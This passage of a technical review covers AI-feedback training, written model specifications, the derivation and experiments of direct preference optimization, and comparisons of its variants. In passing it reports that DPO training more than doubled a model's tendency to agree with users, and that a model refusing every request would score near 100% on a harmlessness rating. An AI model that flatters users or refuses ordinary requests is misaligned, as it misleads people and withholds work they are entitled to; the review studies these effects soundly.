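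*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) provided the missing comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). The Google team trained two versions of a small PaLM 2 language model in the same way, except that one reward model learned from human labels and the other from labels produced by a much larger PaLM 2. They used no constitution. For summaries, the larger model's prompt resembled the instructions that human judges usually get. People then assessed the results.

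| Human assessment | Supervised model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the supervised model | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the supervised model | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, corrected for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |

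People showed no clear preference between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels, choosing the former 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The AI-label model's advantage on harmlessness is large but harder to interpret, because judges rated each reply only as harmless or harmful, and a model that refused every request would have scored close to 100%.

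The large model's labels matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement among people who had judged the same kind of summaries for OpenAI. The comparison favors the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human judge was highly confident. The order of the summaries also affected the model's choices. In 18% of pairs, it chose the same position, nearly always the first, even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. The smallest PaLM 2 did this in 56% of pairs. To address this bias, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

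Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue), but the language models trained with them did about as well. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is evidently only a rough guide to its usefulness in training.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. Instead, a language model scores each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without pairs or preference labels. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the main model changes, which Anthropic had addressed with weekly retraining. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's preferences were used to train a reward model. On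 helpful dialogue, the judge was identical to the model at the start of training, yet training still produced replies that people preferred 66% of the time. The model could apparently recognise good replies more reliably than it could write them.

### Cheaper labels and harder supervision

The developers of AI feedback give two main reasons for it, and the evidence supports one much better than the other.

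The first advantage of AI feedback is its lower cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, names the expense of large-scale human labelling as a main limitation of RLHF and presents AI feedback as a cheaper way to approximate human judgement. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. AI feedback also saves time, because anyone who wants different behaviour can edit a sentence and generate the labels again. Bai and colleagues list this among their reasons for developing the method.

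The second reason is oversight. Bai and colleagues expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks. Human judges might then be unable to tell which of two outputs was better. A model might help them if its abilities kept up with those of the model it was judging and it remained aligned with its developers' aims. On this view, harmlessness was a convenient test case for using models in oversight. They cite amplification and debate as earlier proposals for the same problem.

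The experiments show that AI feedback can work where people could have judged the replies themselves. Crowdworkers can tell that helping someone break into a neighbour's wifi is a bad idea, and they supplied the final scores in both studies. Lee and colleagues also defined a label's accuracy as its agreement with a human label. That is the right standard for a cheap substitute for human labels, but it can't identify a judge that is better than people, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. Testing the oversight motive would require tasks that are too hard for the judges but have answers the researchers know.

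AI feedback could make oversight worse. Bai and colleagues warn that automating decisions may obscure them, and that developers who need less human feedback may deploy systems that people have not observed closely enough. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained by an AI judge can pick up the judge's biases and amplify them. They recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

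### From short principles to long specifications

By 2026 Anthropic's constitution was much longer and had a different role in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens. The constitution absolutely prohibits some things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes the overall change as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles.

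The model now trains on the text of its principles. In 2022 the principles guided the critiques and comparisons, but the finished assistant trained only on the results. Willison reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, got the model to reproduce a long statement of its values. The statement was not in the instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it had been part of the training.

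Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company uses the document at several stages of training and that Claude writes training data from it. Some of this data helps the model learn and understand the constitution, and some consists of conversations in which the constitution might matter or replies that fit its values. The model can learn from all of these by imitation, without comparing replies. Claude also ranks possible replies, which produces preference judgements of the same kind as in 2022. Anthropic's description doesn't give the proportions of each kind of data, so it is unclear how much the training now relies on rankings.

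Models can also judge single replies against written standards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later expanded to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Developers use these rewards for tasks where a program can't check the result. Lee and colleagues tried a similar approach, using marks from 1 to 10.

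OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's reason was that more capable models will face situations their instructions don't cover, and will have to use judgement while remaining under human oversight. The new text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also warns against optimising for a person's immediate approval. Any method that trains on which reply someone preferred runs this risk.

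Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' documents are quite different in spirit, with OpenAI's setting rules for action and Anthropic's emphasising character. OpenAI cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious in its update, as part of retiring its style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

After writing a specification, a developer still has to train a model to match it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and it is testing new ways to teach the values. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, likens this effort to constitutional AI. Both aim to have a model absorb written principles, but neither report describes OpenAI's new training methods, which may or may not involve comparisons.

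| Step | Who or what judges | Preference comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision, 2022 | The model edits its own reply | No |
| Harmlessness labels, 2022 | Feedback model with a written principle | Yes |
| Helpfulness labels, 2022 | People | Yes |
| Direct marks from 1 to 10, 2023 | Language model | No |
| Learning Anthropic's constitution and imitating replies that fit it, 2026 | No judge needed | No |
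| Ranking replies for Anthropic's training data, 2026 | Claude | Yes |
| OpenAI's new methods for teaching its Model Spec, 2026 | Not public | Not public |

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though there is little independent guidance on how to write one. A paper about specifications may therefore cite *Constitutional AI* for the idea of governing a model by written principles without using its preference comparisons.

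## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes how developers use comparisons, whereas Constitutional AI changed who makes them and kept the rest of RLHF. DPO accepts comparisons from any judge. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University (2023) showed that one stage of ordinary training on the comparisons can aim at the same result as RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning. They derived the method by rearranging a formula that RLHF researchers already knew.

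### The derivation

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. For a single prompt, that average is a sum over every possible reply $y$, weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

As before, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model (the "reference") and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, with the same solution. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms in the bracket then merge into one:

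$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of this fraction is the reference model's probability, scaled up more for replies with higher rewards. The scaled numbers don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

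In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\;-\;\ln Z$$

Training can't change $\ln Z$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. This was known before DPO, but the formula was hard to use because $Z$ is a sum over every reply the model could write.

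The new step was to solve the formula for the reward. Multiplying both sides by $Z$, dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

$Z$ is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Call the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, for "win" and "lose". Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\ln Z$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

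$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. To get the DPO loss, put the model in training, $\pi$, in place of the ideal model and apply the same loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

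Developers average this over all the pairs in the dataset and minimise it in the usual way.

### An example in both directions

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B. The reference model writes each half the time, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives $0.5\times e^2=3.69$ for A and $0.5\times e^0=0.5$ for B. Dividing each by their total, 4.19, gives the ideal model's probabilities, which are 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

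We can also work backward from the ideal model to the difference in reward. The model is about 7.4 times as likely to write A as B, and the reference probabilities drop out because they are equal. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, the original difference. As with any Bradley–Terry scores, we can't recover the individual rewards this way.

In real training, we know which replies people chose but not the rewards. Suppose people choose reply A 73% of the time, the rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. The average DPO loss is then lowest when the model writes A with probability 0.88. RLHF would ideally find the same model, but DPO doesn't require anyone to compute a reward.

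Each training step raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. The step is weighted by the probability the model implicitly gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 when the implied difference in reward reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### What DPO keeps and what it removes

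DPO has the same objective, Bradley–Terry assumption and reference model as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the rearrangement loses no generality. If the reference model gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, any rewards that fit the Bradley–Terry model correspond to some language model, apart from a constant for each prompt that has no effect. DPO therefore has the same problems as RLHF with judges who disagree or who prefer answers that only look right.

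DPO requires much less computation and memory than RLHF with PPO, and the core of its loss takes four lines of code. It drops two of the four networks that RLHF with PPO requires, the reward model and the value function. The model also doesn't write any replies during training, which is usually the slow part. Each training pair requires only the probabilities of two existing replies under the model being trained and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says in *Lecture 6* cuts peak memory by about half.

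### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for positive text. The researchers did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence throughout. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. Since the two methods share an objective, PPO must have optimized it poorly.

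To test DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the team reused the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and had GPT-4 judge the results. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. People who compared the two models' Reddit summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, that figure was 54% when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't, so DPO's advantage on summaries was small enough to depend on the judge.

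In the dialogue test, which used Anthropic's comparisons, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the dataset. It did about as well as having a reward model pick the best of 128 replies. However, the only PPO model available for comparison was a public one that the researchers couldn't get to outperform an untrained baseline, so the test is weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO.

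PPO's results depend heavily on how it is implemented. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, but only 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO. With normalised advantages, much larger batches and a reference model that changed slowly during training, PPO raised the score to 44.4%. The original DPO experiments established that DPO worked and needed little tuning, but they are weaker evidence that it outperformed well-tuned PPO.

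### Where the equivalence fails

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but real training uses a limited set of comparisons, from which the two methods can produce different models.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible replies. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first reply beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second reply has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A model that writes the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not produce that model, because the KL penalty for writing the third reply would be infinite.

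The example is extreme. It breaks the condition in Rafailov and colleagues' proof, and real language models give almost any text some tiny probability. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a simulation with eight prompts and eight replies, where DPO raised the probability of one reply from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the comparisons didn't cover it.

PPO is less exposed to this because it keeps sampling from the model during training. If the model drifts towards strange replies, they appear in the next batch, where the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies. DPO trains only on the replies in its dataset, which another model may have written. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a set of safety comparisons. Starting from a model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe replies 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Training first on safe replies from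 the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%.

Running DPO repeatedly on fresh samples helped more. In each round, the researchers had the model write new replies, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again. The safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round, but the replies were still much less helpful than PPO's. This version also brings back the reward model and sampling, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity.

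A third problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the preferred reply to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27. But the model is now half as likely to write the preferred reply, and the lost probability has gone to replies that no one compared.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can be harmful. Probability sometimes moved from the preferred reply to replies with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less safe. The problem arose when the preferred and rejected replies were too similar in the model's internal representation. Filtering out such pairs prevented it.

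### A controlled comparison with PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that the original experiments lacked. They started every run from the same openly released 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2. For each of five datasets, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same comparisons, up to 60,908 per dataset. They tuned the settings for both methods and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

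| Source of comparisons | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Stack Exchange answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Public votes in Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (labels from AI models) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Its clearest advantage was in coding, where it led on every dataset and by 2.9 points on average. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety is less reliable, because nearly all of it comes from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO did especially badly. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

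The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A team with a fixed budget would probably have gained more from better preference data than from switching to PPO, which Ivison and colleagues say requires significantly more computing power. Their comparison of the two algorithms did not account for this difference.

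The gap between PPO and DPO can be much wider on harder tasks. Xu and colleagues tested both on competition programming, where the supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero, and the model wrote meaningless snippets. PPO had an advantage because it learned from test results on the model's own programs, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect ones. But even when DPO was repeated with fresh programs, the model solved only 3.2%.

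### Zephyr and Tülu 2

DPO didn't catch on immediately. When the paper appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were trying and failing to reproduce RLHF, and most open chat models had been trained only on demonstrations. According to Lambert, who took part in much of this work, people didn't find the right data and settings until about that autumn.

The breakthrough was Zephyr (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter chat model that the AI company Hugging Face released in October. The team started from an open model by the French company Mistral and trained it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For the preference comparisons, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four models' answers and GPT-4's ratings of them. They took the highest-rated answer as preferred and picked one of the other three at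 random as rejected.

Zephyr's training used no human labels, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the chat test graded by a language model. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large and was trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

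The next month, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington applied Zephyr's data and settings to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the result, Tülu 2, as the first stable use of DPO at that size. They stress that it needed a very low learning rate, so each training step changed the model only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, DPO raised the largest Tülu 2 model's win rate from 86.6% to 95.1%. The model's score on multilingual questions dropped from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven tests fell slightly.

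These papers used "alignment" in a fairly narrow sense. Tunstall and colleagues say they focused on helpfulness and did not consider safety. When the Tülu 2 team gave Zephyr prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, 64% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 0% for Llama 2 Chat.

DPO opened preference-training research to groups with fewer resources. An RLHF experiment required human labels or a good reward model, as well as engineers who could keep reinforcement learning stable. After Zephyr, a university group could download a base model, a set of comparisons and working code, change one line of the loss and have a result the same day. Because the comparisons were public and fixed, another group could repeat the experiment on identical data. Even well-equipped academics still struggled to run PPO, and the larger datasets in the 2024 comparison had to be cut down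 to save computing power.

DPO was cheap for these groups partly because companies had already paid for the expensive parts. Mistral and Meta had pretrained the base models, and the preference judgements came from OpenAI's products. Training the largest models was still expensive. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 took about a week to train on a 512-core cluster of Google's AI chips.

### DPO in recent open models

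The Allen Institute trains its later models first on demonstrations, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) released separate versions of its models after each stage, at sizes of up to 405 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed the same order, as did *Olmo 3* (2025) for both the model that reasons at length before answering and the one that answers directly.

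*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 preference dataset includes 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT model rather than by people, and another 125,000 that nobody judged. In the second group, the preferred reply comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better.

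Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that came out of academic research. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe a student model that scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems. Training it to imitate answers from either of two weaker models lowered its score, to 70.3% and 46.4% respectively. But when the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the better weak model's answers to the worse one's, its score rose to 81.5%. The student apparently learned from the difference in quality between the two sets of answers.

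Applying the idea to a full-scale model caused problems that the research hadn't covered. The trained model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The best supervised model was not always the best one to start DPO from, so the team couldn't optimize each stage separately. The 2026 study of sycophancy found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's tendency to agree with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-labelled pairs alone caused less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs alone.

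Other open developers still use DPO in some form. Lambert lists Hugging Face's SmolLM3; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combines DPO with a second loss; and Liquid AI's LFM2, which runs it on partly fresh data. Some recent recipes skip DPO. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning follows directly after supervised training, because a program can check the answer to every prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) returns to a reward model for open-ended requests. It uses 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons but not the human choices that came with them. Instead, an openly available reward model scores new replies.

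Lambert thinks DPO can now produce a solid model but not the best one, and that it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models. Most large labs, in this view, have enough engineers to run methods that are harder to manage but perform better at their peak.

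## Whether the variants of direct preference optimization improve on it

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, so it is easy to change, and many researchers have tried to improve it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists 19 variants from 2024 alone. A typical paper identifies a flaw in DPO, changes the loss to fix it and reports better scores. If those gains are real and cumulative, preference training has improved quickly since 2023.

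### Four changes to the loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a response to overfitting in DPO. The DPO loss for one comparison is $-\ln\sigma(\beta g)$, where the gap $g$ is the preferred reply's $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the rejected one's. This loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose 80% of people would prefer reply A to reply B, but the dataset contains only one judgement of that pair. The data then imply a preference of 100% or 0%, and a model that minimizes the DPO loss never writes the losing reply, however strong the KL penalty is set to be. RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model doesn't fit the data perfectly, so it doesn't produce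 the infinite score difference needed to match unanimous data.

IPO replaces the loss with

$$\left(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which is lowest when the gap reaches a fixed target and rises again beyond it. Take two possible replies that the reference model writes equally often, where everyone prefers the first. DPO's ideal model writes the first reply every time. IPO's writes it 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the penalty works again. In a simulation with four replies, DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured a reply that beat all three rivals 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems like these, with no language models.

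KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, removes the need for pairs. Companies can easily collect single judgements, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, while comparisons are scarcer and cost more. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrow from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point. In its default form, the loss is

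$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big)\ \text{for a good reply},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big)\ \text{for a bad one}$$

where $r$ is $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that reply and $z$ estimates the average of $r$ over the model's own replies. A good reply therefore has to gain more probability than the model's replies do on average. The curve flattens at both ends, so training largely ignores a "good" reply that the model considers very unlikely. That helps if someone mislabelled the reply and hurts if the reply was a hard but valuable example.

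Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When they trained Zephyr's supervised model on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 40.0% and KTO 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one reply from each pair. KTO's lead over DPO was less than one point on tests of general knowledge and programming.

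Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference model and the separate stage of supervised training. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model to imitate only the preferred replies in Anthropic's comparisons and saw the rejected replies become more likely too. They therefore added a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss:

$$-\ln p(y_w)-\lambda\ln\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\ln\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

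Here $p$ is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), $p/(1-p)$ gives the corresponding odds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred reply and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, and their ratio is 3. Training raises this ratio while the model learns to imitate the preferred reply. Because there is no reference model, each batch takes half as many passes through a network.

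Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO on Anthropic's data, using a reward model as the judge. ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. But their DPO baseline may have been weak. When they trained Llama 2 with DPO, the model's outputs were too poor to evaluate, although the Tülu 2 team had already used DPO successfully on the same family of models.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, addresses a mismatch between training and use. DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model, but the reference model isn't used when the finished model writes. Suppose the reference model writes the preferred reply 1% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time, and training changes these figures to 4% and 10%. The DPO loss has fallen, but the model still writes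 the rejected reply more often. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that the preferred reply had the lower average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implied reward.

SimPO uses that average directly:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi(y_l)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred reply should win. Dividing by length is essential. Without it, the model wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. Meng and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges replies against its own, and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder, mostly technical requests. SimPO also cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard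 implementation of DPO.

### When researchers test one another's variants

The four papers can't all be right about which method is best. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran ORPO on their own setup and got 36.5% on GSM8K, which was below DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned eight earlier methods and trained each on four starting models. These are some of their results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Method | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral, chat version | Llama 3, pretrained | Llama 3, chat version |
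|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

The pretrained models first went through supervised training. IPO, KTO and ORPO did worse than DPO in every column. They compared better with DPO on Arena-Hard in some settings, but Meng and colleagues concluded that many variants had no advantage over DPO.

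Each new method did well in the paper that introduced it and lost much of its advantage when someone else ran it. This can happen without dishonesty, because all these methods are sensitive to settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, and inventors know their own method best. KTO, for instance, usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. The remedy is for someone who isn't promoting a variant to test many of them under the same conditions.

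### Twenty losses under the same conditions

Li implemented 51 training algorithms in a single program, so that two runs could differ only in their loss. For the main test of DPO variants, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each with different random seeds. The training data were pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems.

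If 19 comparisons against plain DPO were independent, the usual 5% significance threshold would give about a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, a standard correction. None of the alternatives then significantly beat plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower.

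The experiment is good evidence against large, dependable gains, but it can't rule out a modest one for ORPO. Li says the design could usually detect a difference of one point, but it must have been less sensitive than that, because a lead of four points wasn't statistically significant. The repeats also may not have been fully independent, since a software fault made many runs ignore their random seed. Twelve of the 20 methods finished with exactly the same training loss all five times.

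Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of different sizes. One was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning without PPO's value function. In Li's runs, the model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The table shows GSM8K scores. Some figures at 1.5 billion parameters come from reruns after Li fixed the fault.

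| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

SimPO ranked last among the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The KTO paper reported a 13.5-point advantage for KTO on this test. In Li's comparison, which used different models and data, KTO led by 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trailed by 3.6 at 7 billion.

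SimPO's settings may explain part of its poor start. Li says the variants ran with their published defaults but lists $\beta$ as 0.1 for SimPO, where Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. A lower $\beta$ makes the margin much harder to meet. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 2, the preferred reply meets the margin when its average token is 1.3 times as probable as the rejected reply's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it has to be about 148 times as probable. But SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same listed settings, so they can't be the whole explanation.

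SimPO's first place is also uncertain. It led DPO by only 2 points, and Li didn't rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after fixing the random seeds, so each score comes from a single run. The scores in the table also count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Accepting the answer anywhere in the reply would give SimPO about 81% and the model that imitated correct solutions about 80%, so most of the gap between those two methods in the table reflects how the models formatted their answers.

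Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small number of added parameters, so Li also tried LoRA at 3 billion parameters. It made no clear difference there, and SimPO still came last.

From all these runs, Li estimates how much each choice affects the GSM8K score:

| Choice | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 50 points |
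| Broad type of training | 10 points |
| Learning from fresh replies or from a fixed dataset | 9 points |
| Loss function | 1 point |

The figure for size mostly reflects pretraining, since the starting models already differed by 56 points. The figure for the loss function looks too low, because DPO, IPO and KTO were about 3 points apart at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly 4 apart at 7 billion, and SimPO's results varied far more. Even so, the choice among losses that keep a reference model made less difference than training the model on its own fresh attempts, at least at 1.5 billion parameters.

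These effects also depend heavily on the test. Scores for five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task the models were trained on, but only 0.54 points on harder mathematics problems. Across six methods, the average on three tests of general reasoning varied by 0.47 points. None of these tests measures alignment, so a variant could make a model more honest, or better at refusing dangerous requests, without changing its scores on them.

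### Comparing answers in pairs or scoring them singly

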